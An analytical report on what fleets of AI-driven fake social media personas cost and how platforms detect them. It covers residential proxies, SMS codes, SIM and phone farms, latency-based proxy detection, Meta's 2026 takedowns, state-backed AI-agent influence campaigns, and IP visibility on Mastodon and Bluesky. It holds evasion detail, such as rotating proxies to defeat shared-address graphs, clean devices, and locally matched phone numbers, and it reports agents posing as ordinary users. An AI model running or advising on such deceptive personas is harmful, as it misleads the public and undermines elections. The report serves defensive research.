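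All four systems therefore rely on an operator having fewer addresses, devices or hours than accounts. Zhao and colleagues thought it would be unattractive for a spammer to tie each account to one machine. The accounts would be idle whenever their machine was offline, and investigators who caught one account would find all the others at the same address. These objections made sense for a spammer with 50 accounts per hijacked computer, but they don't apply to someone who can get a reliable address for every account. Separate addresses may also take up less of the budget for a fleet of AI personas, since an operator may need only a few hundred accounts and may keep them for months.

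Facebook (2020) described a method for catching new fake accounts that have passed its registration checks, which look for signs such as a suspicious email or IP address. The method tries to catch them before they have made enough connections with real users to do harm. At WeChat, over 90 per cent of malicious accounts behaved like ordinary users and made friends before they were put to use, according to Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021). This delay gives the platform more logins to compare, and an operator has to keep the accounts from sharing addresses in all of them. One slip might not expose a fleet, though. BotGraph ignores any pair of accounts that have shared addresses in only one autonomous system, because millions of honest users have done the same.

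## What a separate connection costs an attacker

An operator who wants a separate address for every account can now rent household connections from a residential proxy service. Many of these services charge by the amount of data a customer sends, regardless of how many addresses the customer uses.

The bot-detection company Castle bought one gigabyte of proxy traffic for about $2.70 and used it to send tiny requests to its own server. The 780,605 requests arrived from 599,549 different addresses, or more than 2,000 addresses for each cent spent. By comparison, Tor's relay operators put the price of buying one IPv4 address at €50 to €55. Castle had each address only briefly, but an attacker needs one only long enough to log in to an account and post.

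### What residential proxies do to address rules

A proxy customer's traffic goes first to the service's gateway, which passes it to a device in somebody's home. That device forwards it to the platform, so the platform sees the home's IP address. Most commercial services work this way, according to *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026). Depending on the service, the customer can use a different home's address for every request or keep the same one for a while.

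Mi, Feng and colleagues (2019) published the first large study of these services, *Resident Evil*. Between June and November 2017 they rented five services for a total of $2,800 and sent 62 million requests through them to their own web servers, which recorded where each request came from. They found 6.18 million addresses and, using a classifier they had trained, labelled 95 per cent of them residential. Only 2.2 per cent of all the addresses were on any blacklist they checked.

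The five services' addresses were spread over 28,035 /16 ranges, about 43 per cent of the 65,536 that can exist. A rule that counts by /16, like Bitcoin's default, would therefore treat most of a small fleet's connections as separate parties. Counting by autonomous system is no longer much better. IPinfo, which sells data about IP addresses, saw residential proxies in more than 33,000 autonomous systems within 30 days, and APNIC counted only about 78,000 in the whole internet.

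These pools also defeat BotGraph's search for accounts that move between the same networks. Suppose 1,000 accounts each log in once a day for a month, each time from a random address in a pool the size of Castle's. About 25 of the half a million pairs of accounts would use the same address on the same day. Almost certainly no pair would do so twice, and BotGraph ignores pairs that share an address only once. Even with 100,000 accounts, only about six of the five billion pairs would share an address twice.

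Household proxies don't last long. In Mi and colleagues' study, 90 per cent of the addresses relayed traffic for 14.5 minutes or less. An account that appears at a different household in a different city on every visit looks odd, because most people connect from the same few places. Short-lived connections are also poorly suited to attacks on peer-to-peer networks. The Sybils that made files unreachable on IPFS had to stay online for days to get into routing tables.

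Some sellers offer steadier addresses, which are registered to internet providers but seem to lead to machines in data centres. Castle concluded that a significant part of what it bought was of this kind. In 1,421 of the /24 ranges, it saw more than 125 different addresses within a day, about half the range or more. Those ranges must have supplied between 30 and 61 per cent of the addresses it received. Addresses from real homes rarely cluster like that, so a defender can spot such ranges by counting addresses per /24. Castle thinks it is often safer to block the whole range than individual addresses. An operator therefore has to choose between scattered addresses that soon disappear and steady ones that are easier to group.

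### Where the connections come from

Sellers say that the owners of the devices have agreed to take part, and some have. Certain apps pay people for the use of their connection, and IPinfo reports that even small payments attract users in countries such as Brazil, India and Vietnam. But of the 547,497 devices that Mi and colleagues could identify, 43 per cent were things like web cameras, video recorders and printers, whose owners seem unlikely to have agreed. They also found 67 programs that turned computers into proxies, 50 of which antivirus tools classed as malicious.

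Far fewer companies run residential proxy networks than sell access to them. Mi and colleagues found 17 services in 2017, and *The Largest Dataset of Residential Proxy Service Websites* (Dao, 2025) lists 713 websites. Most of these must be resellers, because Proxyway's *Proxy Market Research 2026* (2026) estimates that only 10 to 15 companies have their own networks, and that about half of those overlap. Proxyway reviews proxy services, so it is better informed about prices than about harm. Resale was already common in 2017, when one of the five services that Mi and colleagues rented was reselling another's connections.

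One researcher told iTnews, for its article *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem*, that sellers also typically exaggerate how many addresses they have. The researcher had counted 190,052 addresses from all residential proxy services in Australia and New Zealand over seven days, which is far fewer than the sellers advertise but plenty for an influence campaign in either country.

### Whether takedowns reduce supply

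In May 2024 police arrested YunHe Wang, the alleged administrator of a residential proxy service called 911 S5. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*, Wang spread malware through VPN programs and pirated software, and the infected computers had used more than 19 million IP addresses. Sales between 2018 and July 2022 came to about $99 million, according to the indictment. That period ended almost two years before the arrest, so the police operation probably took few connections off the market, but it did stop an attempt to relaunch the service under another name.

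Google's action against IPIDEA was a better test, because that network was running at the time. *No Place Like Home Network*, Google's announcement of 28 January 2026, calls IPIDEA the world's largest residential proxy network in its subtitle. Google went to court to take down the domains that managed the network, and says it cut the pool of devices by millions (iTnews, *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network*). In a single week that month, Google had seen over 550 groups of attackers use IPIDEA (Help Net Security, *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*). Most of the reported uses were hacking and espionage, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Disrupts Extensive Residential Proxy Networks* also mentions information operations.

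Many of the connections stayed on sale elsewhere. IPinfo's *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground* found that about nine in ten of IPIDEA's addresses also appeared in the pools of supposed competitors. A few weeks after the action, Proxyway bought a week's access to another brand and received 2.02 million addresses. Of these, 38 per cent were among 16.2 million that IPIDEA had used in January. An overlap this large is hard to explain without shared devices, though it doesn't prove them, because internet providers reassign addresses and neighbours can share one.

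Google came to a similar view when it acted in July against NetNut, a network of at least 2 million devices that it describes as a botnet. Google (2026) wrote that after the IPIDEA action, proxy operators who lost devices had bought capacity from their competitors, which made individual networks look resilient. It concluded that lasting disruption would require action against several connected providers. NetNut was also one of the 13 companies in Proxyway's spring market report, which describes it as a publicly traded supplier to large businesses, so customers who avoid openly criminal suppliers may still be renting hijacked televisions.

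Proxyway reports that the price of residential traffic fell by up to 70 per cent between 2023 and 2025, a period that includes the arrest in the 911 S5 case. In spring 2026 prices at the major sellers had levelled off and begun to rise slightly, but a gigabyte on the grey market still cost $0.30 or less. The IPIDEA action may have contributed to the rise, as may demand from AI companies, which use the same proxies to collect data from websites. Several sellers credit that demand for their growth. Proxyway gathered most of its data in March and April, too early to show any effect of the NetNut action.

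### Phone numbers, SIM cards and handsets

A fleet usually needs phone numbers as well as connections, because most platforms text a code to new users to confirm that they have a number. Sellers offer to receive these codes for a fee. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science* led by Anton Dek and Jon Roozenbeek, introduced an index of these fees for over 500 platforms in 197 countries.

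The codes are cheap on most platforms. The global average was 8 cents for Meta, 10 cents for X and Instagram, and 11 cents for TikTok, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Maleki and colleagues used prices from 2013 and 2014, when Google codes cost 14 cents, so a decade of phone checks doesn't seem to have made codes more expensive. Prices vary far more between countries than between platforms. Averaged over platforms, a code cost 26 cents in the United States and 10 cents in Britain, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID.

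High prices in a country protect a platform only if users can see where an account comes from. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts display a phone number, so an operator who wants to look local needs a local number. In the month before 61 national elections, the price of a verification code rose by an average of 15 per cent for WhatsApp and 12 per cent for Telegram. The researchers found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in Russia can post about American politics without most readers noticing its origin.

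The listed price can also understate the real cost. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, codes from one big seller worked 21 per cent of the time and codes from another over 90 per cent. If a buyer had to pay for failures, a $0.26 code with a 21 per cent success rate would cost $1.24 per verified account. Much of the difference in success rates comes from the type of number. Platforms have learned to recognise virtual numbers, which businesses can buy by the thousand, but have trouble telling a physical SIM card in a rack from one in a customer's phone.

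Sellers keep such cards in SIM farms. In October 2025, police in Latvia seized 1,200 SIM boxes, devices that hold and operate many cards at once, together with 40,000 SIM cards. The network using them had offered numbers from over 80 countries and set up close to 50 million fake accounts, according to Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025). That would be about 1,250 accounts for each card seized, although the farm had probably used and thrown away many others. Either way, a card adds very little to the cost of each account. Dek notes that one card can serve hundreds of platforms, so if one platform limits the accounts per number, a seller can still recover the card's cost on the others.

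Some operators buy real phones as well. Doublespeed, an American start-up, sells companies the use of social media accounts run largely by AI. Its website said it imitated natural use on physical devices so that its posts would look human to platforms' algorithms, as 404 Media reported in *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media*. Clients pay $1,500 to $7,500 a month, according to Wilkins in *AI “Phone Farm” Startup Gets Funding from Marc Andreessen*.

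A hacker who broke into Doublespeed in late 2025 could control more than 1,000 smartphones, according to 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers*. The hacker provided a list of over 400 TikTok accounts, about half of which were promoting products, mostly without disclosing that the posts were ads. Doublespeed had enough phones to give each listed account its own, which would have defeated WeChat's points for shared devices. But the hacker also saw a list of proxies, according to Wilkins's *Hacker Busts Startup Running Huge Web of AI-Generated “Influencers” on Instagram*. Doublespeed presumably needed the proxies because phones on one line would share an address. The company stayed in business after the exposure, and a hacker later broke in again and tried to make the accounts post memes about its investor, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises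 a16z-Backed Phone Farm*.

### The monthly cost of a fleet

These prices allow a rough estimate of what it costs to run *N* personas for a month:

*C* = *N*(*dp* + *s*/*L*)

Here *d* is the number of gigabytes each persona uses in a month, *p* is the price of a gigabyte, *s* is the cost of setting up an account, and *L* is the number of months an account lasts before the platform removes it. Dividing *s* by *L* gives the set-up cost per month. If accounts last half a month, for example, the operator pays for two sets of them every month.

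The least certain figure is *d*. Castle's requests averaged only about 1.3 kilobytes, but a persona needs far more data to scroll through pictures and videos as a person would. The table uses 1 gigabyte a month, priced at either the grey-market rate of $0.30 or Castle's higher rate of $2.70. It sets *s* at $0.26, the average price of an American code in the year to July 2025.

| Price per GB | Life of an account | Per persona | 35 personas | 1,000 personas | 100,000 personas |
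|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.70 | 6 months | $2.74 | $96 | $2,743 | $274,333 |
| $0.30 | 6 months | $0.34 | $12 | $343 | $34,333 |
| $0.30 | 1 week | $1.41 | $50 | $1,414 | $141,429 |
| $0.30 | 1 day | $8.10 | $284 | $8,100 | $810,000 |

If accounts last six months, data makes up most of the cost at either price. At $0.30 per gigabyte, data costs 30 cents a month and set-up costs 4 cents. The two are equal when *L* = *s*/(*dp*), which here is about 26 days. If accounts last less time than that, set-up costs more than data, and removing each account after a day instead of six months makes the fleet almost 24 times as expensive. At $2.70 per gigabyte, set-up costs more than data only if accounts last less than three days. Faster removal therefore raises costs by the largest proportion for operators with cheap connections.

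The formula doesn't include the number of addresses, so the operator of a fleet of 1,000 accounts pays the same for data whether the fleet uses ten addresses or a million. In the earlier forum example, each extra address cost the attacker 20 cents, but with rotating proxies, a limit on accounts per address would add almost nothing to an operator's bill.

A rule that required a separate phone for each persona would cost an operator more. If a second-hand handset costs $60 and lasts two years, it adds $2.50 a month to each persona, which raises the lowest figure in the table from $0.34 to $2.84. The $60 is an invented price, but a much cheaper handset could still cost more than the data. The operator can reuse the phone after losing an account, though, if the platform doesn't recognise it.

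The formula also understates what early removal costs the operator, because it treats a new account as being as useful as an old one. Suppose a persona needs two months to gather followers before it can influence anyone. With the cheaper data, an account that lasts six months then gives four useful months at about $0.51 each. An account that lasts ten weeks gives only about ten useful days, at almost $3 per useful month. If the platform removes accounts within two months, the operator pays for accounts that never influence anyone.

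Even so, these are small sums for a political campaign or a company. Thirty-five personas, enough to dominate many comment threads, cost between $12 and $284 a month in the cases in the table. That will hardly deter someone who needs a few dozen accounts to last until an election, though the price of separate connections may discourage anyone who wants 100,000 accounts for a few dollars' worth of advertising.

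### Detecting proxies by their delays

Even if separate addresses are cheap, defenders can look for signs that the person using an address is somewhere else. The obvious way is to keep a list of known proxies, which is cheap to build because a defender can also collect 600,000 addresses for $2.70. But household addresses pass quickly from one user to another, so the list soon goes out of date. Some of the addresses Mi and colleagues found were later blacklisted, on average 22 days after the researchers first saw them, and by then an address may well belong to someone else.

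Delays are harder to disguise. When an operator routes traffic through a distant home, a message takes longer to reach the operator's browser than to reach the home, and a server can measure both times. *CalcuLatency* (Ramesh, Winter and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector based on this difference.

CalcuLatency's server sends 100 short messages to a page in the visitor's browser and keeps the fastest round-trip time. It then probes the visible address, and the machine there, or a router near it, answers without involving the browser. In the paper's example, a user in India visits an American server through a VPN in Canada. The round trip takes 250 milliseconds to the browser and 35 to the VPN, a difference of 215. With a direct connection the two times should be nearly the same, so CalcuLatency reports a distant proxy when they differ by more than 50 milliseconds. The browser can't narrow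 the gap by replying early, because it must send back a random number contained in each message, and replying late widens the gap.

Ramesh and colleagues tested this on VPN products and on volunteers from 37 countries. The detector flagged 2 of the 210 connections recorded as direct (0.95 per cent), but one of these flags was apparently correct, because the volunteer seems to have forgotten that Apple's Private Relay was on. The published false negative rate of 2.9 per cent includes only misses where the VPN server was actually more than 650 miles from the user. With all misses included, the rate is 14 per cent overall and 36 per cent for volunteers, who often used a nearby server.

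How much distance matters depends on who runs the fleet. Someone abroad who poses as local voters by routing traffic through local home connections should be fairly easy to detect, because the traffic has to cross a border or an ocean to reach those homes. A domestic consultant who does the same from the next city will probably go unnoticed. A phone farm where each phone uses its own mobile connection will probably go unnoticed too, because it uses no proxy.

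The tests also involved mostly VPN servers. About 94 per cent of these answered the simplest kind of probe, compared with only 56 per cent of direct connections. Household proxies sit behind the same sort of router as direct connections, so they may also answer less often. CalcuLatency can instead measure the delay to a router along the way, but this is less accurate. However, a household proxy sends traffic through a gateway before it reaches the home, and a gateway far from both the attacker and the home adds delay, which should make the proxy easier to detect. A test on household proxies would be needed to find out which effect is stronger.

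Later work suggests that the signal doesn't depend on one kind of proxy software. *The Discriminative Power of Cross-layer RTTs in Fingerprinting Proxy Traffic* (2025) tested ten proxy protocols and detected over 70 per cent of proxied traffic for each website while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of other traffic. Results were almost the same for nine of the ten. The study was about censors trying to detect people who evade their blocks. A censor watches the network from a different position than a platform does, so a platform's rates may differ.

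Even a correct detection is weak evidence that a single account is abusive, because plenty of honest people use VPNs. Ramesh and colleagues warn against using the method as the only sign of abuse. It is more informative about groups. If 5 per cent of a platform's users connect through distant proxies, 40 unrelated accounts should include about two of them. If 30 of the 40 do, and all 40 support the same candidate, chance is not a believable explanation. The platform would then have to rule out a shared innocent reason, such as living in a country that blocks the platform.

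## What connection data showed Meta and X in 2026

People who run influence campaigns use proxies, but platforms still catch some of them. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, describes nine networks of fake accounts that the company removed, mostly in the first half of the year, as well as several offshoots of a Russian campaign called Doppelganger. Five of the nine hid behind proxies. All of the influence networks used generative AI in some form that Meta could recognise, from profile photos to automated production of text, pictures and video.

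Meta says it identified the networks through "behavioral signals, technical indicators, and network analysis", and that these are hard to mask completely even with AI. That is plausible, since the methods tested at Hotmail and Facebook years ago barely used what accounts wrote. "Technical indicators" presumably include addresses and devices, though Meta doesn't define the term. The case studies give much less detail about how each investigation began.

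| Origin and main targets | Facebook and Instagram accounts | Proxies mentioned | What led Meta to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and Spain, aimed at France and West and Central Africa | 14 | No | Not stated |
| Israel, aimed at France, Britain and others | 1,259 | No | Its own regional investigation |
| Iran, aimed at Nigeria, South Africa and others | 34 | Yes | Not stated |
| Russia, aimed at Hungary | 6 | Yes | Its own investigation |
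| Russia, aimed mainly at France | 15 | No | Tip from another company |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria, aimed at Europe and the United States | 88 | No | Not stated |
| Russia, aimed at Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East and Africa | 16 | Yes | Not stated |
| Iran, aimed mainly at Azerbaijan | 111 | Yes | Not stated |
| Iran, aimed at the United States | 35 | Yes | Its own investigation |

Only four of the nine case studies give any starting point for the investigation, and none identifies the signal that first linked two accounts, so a network address might have been decisive in several of them or in none.

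We also can't judge how well proxies work from the five caught networks that used them. Suppose 100 networks were active and 80 used proxies. If Meta caught 10 per cent of those 80 and 30 per cent of the other 20, it would catch eight networks with proxies and six without. More than half of the networks caught would have used proxies, much as in the real report, even though proxies cut an operator's risk of being caught by two-thirds.

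Networks that use AI don't always use it to vary their posts. The people behind the Ukrainian and Bulgarian network used language models to write original articles for their websites, but one cluster of their accounts still posted identical narratives within a very short time of one another. A detector from before language models could have found that cluster. Meta's success against nine networks that all used AI is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that Meta can catch networks that use AI to vary everything they post.

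### Two fleets of more than half a million

Fraudsters ran the largest groups in the report. One had more than 500,000 accounts and Pages, which filled Facebook Groups with AI-generated pictures and emotional religious or political posts. People who responded were told they had won a prize, then that they had to pay a fee to receive it. The accounts claimed to be in many countries, but a few devices ran a disproportionate share of them, and Meta linked the core of the group to people in Nigeria.

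The operators also put coded strings in their posts, which Meta believes they used to track campaigns. Anyone reading the posts could have noticed the strings, but only Meta could see that the accounts shared devices. It would also be much easier for the operators to drop the strings than to stop sharing devices. At the invented price of $60 per handset used earlier, giving each of the 500,000 accounts its own phone would cost $30 million, which few gift-card scams could justify. WeChat's points for shared devices were designed for this situation, and illustrating the accounts with AI did not change it.

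The other group consisted of more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, mostly created in Pakistan. They had posted little or nothing and had few connections, so methods that compare what accounts do had almost nothing to work with. Meta thinks someone created them with a script, in bursts, and was storing them until they looked old enough to be useful. Meta noticed instead that many of the Hindi names were impossible, including strings of repeated consonants roughly equivalent to "SSSSS KKKKK". There were other signs at registration, which Meta doesn't describe. WeChat's experience suggests they probably included IP address ranges, phone prefixes and devices.

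The names will stop being a useful clue, because any language model can produce believable Hindi names. At this scale, an operator would find it harder to avoid opening accounts in bursts. If the operator had opened only 1,000 a day to attract less attention, it would have needed 19 months to open the same number.

Stored accounts save influence campaigns time, because an operator who buys one that is already a year old doesn't have to spend months making it look established. Some of the fake profiles in the French and Spanish network appear to have come from account farms. Bought accounts also make registration data harder to interpret. If one supplier sells accounts to twenty customers, the accounts may all share an address range and a phone prefix from the day they were opened, and a system that groups them by those details will find the supplier. It would still need later logins or behaviour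 to tell which accounts belong to the same customer.

### Operators who kept their accounts apart

Smaller networks were more careful about their connections. The Iranian network aimed at Africa had 23 Facebook and 11 Instagram accounts, with personas that included researchers, nurses and women's rights advocates. According to Meta, its operators used proxy addresses and "clean devices" to minimise overlaps in infrastructure. A clean device is presumably one with no record of running other fake accounts. If the operators did this consistently, a graph of shared addresses and devices would have shown no links between the accounts.

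One Russian network registered its accounts with phone numbers from the places where its personas claimed to live, and also used proxies. This removed the mismatch between phone number and IP address that had marked most fakes at WeChat. The Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan had separate staff and devices for each of its media brands, and kept accounts in reserve in case Meta removed the others. Separating brands takes fewer staff and devices than separating every account. It may not have hidden the links within a brand, but it would have made it harder for an investigator who found one brand to find the next.

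A terrorist group on the border of Afghanistan and Pakistan also spread its accounts across many devices, but Meta still removed about 1,600 of its accounts, Pages and groups. The group posted propaganda for official terrorist media outlets, so its content may well have given it away. Content wouldn't expose an AI persona that posts ordinary political opinions in the same way.

Even a careful operator can't easily give each account a separate purpose. Both of these Iranian networks used fake accounts to comment on their own posts and make the posts look popular. The Israeli network did this on a larger scale, with 215 Facebook and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Its operators connected their software to a commercial AI service, which wrote comments to suit each post. Clusters of automated accounts then left those comments on the network's main accounts. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child".

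Even if every child account posted different comments from its own address, the children still had to comment under the same mother accounts. SynchroTrap used this kind of overlap at Facebook by comparing which pages accounts liked. In an invented example, if two people each comment on 20 of their country's 10,000 public pages, chosen at random, they should have 20 × 20 / 10,000, or 0.04, pages in common on average, so two children that share ten mothers stand out.

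Real people don't choose pages at random, though. If two supporters of the same party each pick their 20 pages from the 100 that cover its politics, they should have four in common by chance, and committed activists might easily share ten. The method works best when the pages have little in common except their operator. The Israeli network may have been exposed in this way, because it promoted unrelated causes in Togo, France and Iran, and Meta believes it worked for several clients. If the same accounts served several clients, they would have commented on pages that few real people read together. Meta says only that it found the network while investigating suspected activity in the region.

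### Thirty-five accounts and 79,400 followers

The Iranian network aimed at Americans had just 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. Its personas were activists, students and graphic designers who claimed to live in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. They ran meme accounts about American politics and tagged real journalists and politicians. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, an average of at least 2,560 followers per Instagram account. The meme accounts probably had most of these followers, some of which may have been fake. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* reports that the operators also messaged political figures and news outlets to propose collaborations, and that none of these attempts succeeded. A Meta spokesperson described the engagement as "meaningful but limited".

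The operators connected only through proxies and hosting companies in the United States and Canada. By the estimate in the previous section, a fleet of this size costs less than $300 a month to run. Buying an IPv4 address for each account, at €55 apiece, would have cost €1,925, or about 2.4 cents per follower. Buying a $60 phone for each account would have cost $2,100. These sums would be trivial for a government even if a platform's rules made them ten times higher.

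Losing an audience is a much bigger setback, so Meta's best chance to hurt this network was to find it early. The accounts seem to have been active for several months, long enough to attract most of the followers that made them worth running.

Their choice of connection might have helped an investigator. Students in Atlanta normally reach Instagram through a home or mobile provider, so a login from a hosting company is unusual, although some VPN users' logins look the same. As with distant proxies, the clue is useful only after other evidence suggests that the 35 accounts belong together.

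Doppelganger's recent history suggests that small networks may become more common. The campaign had run huge numbers of crude advertisements. That activity stopped for over a month early in 2026 and then resumed, but the organisations behind it were also setting up smaller campaigns with different tactics. The three whose size Meta gives had 14, 38 and 83 accounts. Meta attributes the change to years of pressure from its own defences, and argues that constant adaptation reduces the campaigns' quality and reach. The change could also leave the campaigns so small that the price of addresses hardly matters.

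### Accounts run by AI agents

On 18 September 2026 The New York Times reported that state-backed groups in China and Iran, along with two Israeli companies, had used AI agents in influence campaigns. An agent can operate software and carry out a series of tasks without a person directing each step. According to The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), the campaigns relied on freely available Chinese models. Hundreds of agents set up accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with political posts, and coordinated their messages. US officials and researchers considered the campaigns fairly crude, but said they were among the first known cases in which agents built on Chinese models handled nearly the whole process.

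One of the Israeli companies was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. Another account of the investigation, the Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, reports that IntelEye's agents ran on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ahead of Israel's elections. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, denied that the company runs influence campaigns and described the work as defensive research into how people could misuse such models.

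The Express Tribune refers to thousands of accounts under the agents' control, but Sellek said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 and only about 1,000 worked. He also said the agents had little success in boosting engagement. If the seller gave no refunds, each working account cost about ten times the advertised price. The platforms may have disabled the other 9,000, or the seller may have supplied bad accounts. IntelEye's agents took over accounts that someone else had opened, so they are no evidence that an agent can get through registration, and the state-backed campaigns are better evidence of that.

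The Iranian campaign in the Times report looks very much like Meta's 35 accounts. It had nearly 80,000 followers, it was active in the first half of the year, and its personas posed as ordinary Americans in major cities who shared memes and tagged journalists. If the two are the same campaign, the descriptions differ on how much AI did. Meta mentions only that AI generated some of the content, while according to the Times report, agents ran almost everything. Meta may have known about the agents and left them out, or it may not have known, because a login record shows where a connection comes from but not whether a person or a program is using it.

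In the August report, Meta wrote that it had "not yet seen these capabilities deployed extensively at scale by threat actors". The Times investigation doesn't really contradict this, since IntelEye's 1,000 working accounts are few beside the 575,000 that Meta found in storage, and "extensively at scale" doesn't rule out smaller deployments. But the 35 accounts show why scale may be the wrong thing to watch for, since an agent could run a network of that size on very little computing power.

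Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* offers some support for Meta's view. The company, a contractor that tracks foreign influence campaigns, found between 5,000 and 11,000 inauthentic accounts each for China and Russia on X throughout 2024–2026. Those accounts halved their posting over the period, and Two Six thinks their operators are using AI to improve quality. However, its count would miss an agent that passes for an ordinary user, so a flat total could mean that operators aren't using agents to open accounts or that the new accounts are harder to recognise.

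Agents don't reduce the number of connections a fleet needs. To open an account, an agent still needs a network address, a device and often a phone number. Kyle Crichton, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the Times that agents can "blend in and look more like a human user", but behaving like one doesn't change who owns the address. Meta similarly argues that attackers can't automate real-world infrastructure.

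Agents do reduce labour, and that could weaken a different kind of evidence. Investigators linked many of Tor's malicious relays by the habits that come from managing servers in bulk. Someone with a separate agent for each persona could avoid many of those habits. The agents might still share habits, for instance if they all run the same program and respond to a failed login in the same way. Neither Meta's report nor the Times investigation shows whether those habits are easier to spot than a tired employee's mistakes.

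### What removal totals leave out

X removed about 200,000 accounts in August 2026, over a hundred times as many as in all nine of Meta's influence networks combined. Outsiders can't tell from the total alone whether the accounts belonged to one operator or to thousands. To learn anything about connection data from it, they would need to know how many addresses and devices the accounts used, which signal first drew attention to them, and how many owners successfully appealed.

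It is also unclear how much of the takedown concerned political influence. Two Six counted at most 22,000 Chinese and Russian accounts on X. Even if X removed all of them, around 178,000 of the accounts it took down would have been something else, such as commercial spam or political accounts that Two Six hadn't recognised.

In a report on its practices in Europe, Meta (2026) says it acted against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, a rise of almost 60 per cent. Over the same period, its estimate of the share of daily active people on Facebook who were fake rose from about 4 per cent to 5 per cent. The larger total doesn't necessarily mean that detection improved, because attackers may have opened many more accounts.

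That estimate is the closest thing to a published figure for the fake accounts Meta misses. At 5 per cent, there would be 50 million fake accounts for every billion people who use Facebook each day. The estimate doesn't show how many of those belong to fleets of AI personas, and that number could double without noticeably changing the total. Any estimate of this kind also depends on people or software recognising the fakes, so a persona good enough to pass for a person would probably be counted as a real one.

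Meta found one of the nine networks only after OpenAI shared information. The network's personas promoted the "International Burke Institute", an invented think tank, and had AI-generated photos, videos and biographies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes activity that OpenAI had disrupted, mostly social media posts promoting the institute's website. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Meta may have missed the network because it was so small, with only about 200 followers on Facebook and about 200 on Instagram.

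OpenAI can report people who use its own models, but it cannot see operators who run freely available models on their own computers. The agent campaigns that the Times described used such models, so the platforms may be the only companies with records of a fleet like that.

Outside lists can help measure missed accounts as well as find networks. Zhao and colleagues used other email providers' spam reports to estimate how many Hotmail accounts their graph had missed. For networks that OpenAI and others report, Meta could similarly publish how many of the accounts it had already flagged.

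Another approach is to plant fake accounts and see whether the platform catches them. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, does this from outside the platforms. Its *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment that assessed how well platforms block new fake accounts, remove existing ones and remove the activity they generate. If 40 of a tester's 100 fake accounts are still there after a month, the platform has missed 40 per cent of them. The result applies only to accounts like the tester's, and a test of engagement sold in bulk would reveal little about 35 personas maintained for months. A platform could run a more demanding test itself, with a few hundred AI personas on separate household connections, and publish the share that its investigators found.

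## Who sees the connection behind an account on Mastodon, Bluesky and Nostr

Meta and X run the servers that their users log in to, so they can compare the IP addresses behind accounts and remove them. On Mastodon, Bluesky and Nostr, different parties do these two jobs. To see who could detect a fleet there, we can follow a post that an invented user, Ana, writes at home from the IP address 203.0.113.7.

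### Mastodon: only the home server

Mastodon is a program that anyone can install to run a social media server. People on different servers can follow one another because the servers exchange posts through a shared protocol, ActivityPub. When Ana posts from her phone, the phone sends the post to her home server, the one where she has her account.

A Mastodon user's home server keeps her IP address. Its administrators can look up the address she last logged in from and all her other known addresses, according to Mastodon's *Admin Account*. By default, the software also logs every request it serves, as Mastodon's configuration guide explains. publicinterest.town's *Privacy Policy* allows the server to store a user's latest address for up to 12 months. This wording is common on Mastodon servers because most administrators use the policy that comes with the software, as *Privacy Policies on the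 Fediverse* found from 351 policies and a survey of 104 administrators.

An administrator can therefore look for shared addresses much as Hotmail did, though among far fewer accounts. Mastodon's *Admin IpBlock* describes settings that reject sign-ups from an address range or hold them for approval. If the server sits behind a service such as Cloudflare and the administrator hasn't set this up correctly, Mastodon may record Cloudflare's address for everyone, and unrelated users will look like a fleet.

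Ana's server next sends her post to the inbox of each recipient on other servers, as O'Reilly's *The ActivityPub Protocol* illustrates. Each request contains the post, the time, a signature and a link to the public key that verifies the signature. It comes from her server's IP address and doesn't include Ana's own.

A valid signature doesn't show that a user logged in. Barrett and nightpool (2024) explain in *ActivityPub and HTTP Signatures* that the home server normally holds its users' private keys and signs for them, so the signature verifies the sender "or at least the server". A server's owner can therefore create 10,000 accounts, give each a key and publish posts from all of them without any account logging in. If another administrator asks for the login records, the owner can invent them.

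Spammers can also use servers that other people run. *Navigating Decentralized Online Social Networks* (2025) describes attackers who take over abandoned servers and use them to flood the network with follow requests and promotional posts. In February 2024, spammers automatically opened accounts on small servers that had left registration open, and used them to spam the rest of the network. Those servers had received the spammers' IP addresses, but often nobody was checking them. Since version 4.2.8, Mastodon has switched open registration to manual approval if no moderator has been active for a week, unless the server's owner turns this off.

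### Bluesky: the account's data server

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) describes how Bluesky splits the work of a social network among several services. Ana's account is on a personal data server, which logs her in and stores her posts, likes and follows. A relay collects new records from all the data servers and publishes them as a single stream, the firehose. An App View indexes the stream so apps can display posts and replies. Labellers also read the stream and attach labels such as "spam", which users can choose to act on.

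Only the data server needs Ana's address. It passes her signed post to the relay. Bluesky's *Relay Updates for Sync v1.1* (2025) explains that the relay checks the signature and whether the change fits the rest of her records. The relay sees the data server's address, and nothing about Ana's connection goes into the firehose. Most requests from her app to the App View also pass through her data server. Some apps contact Bluesky's App View directly, but according to Bluesky's *Rate Limits*, those requests can't include a login. The App View receives the address but not the account it belongs to.

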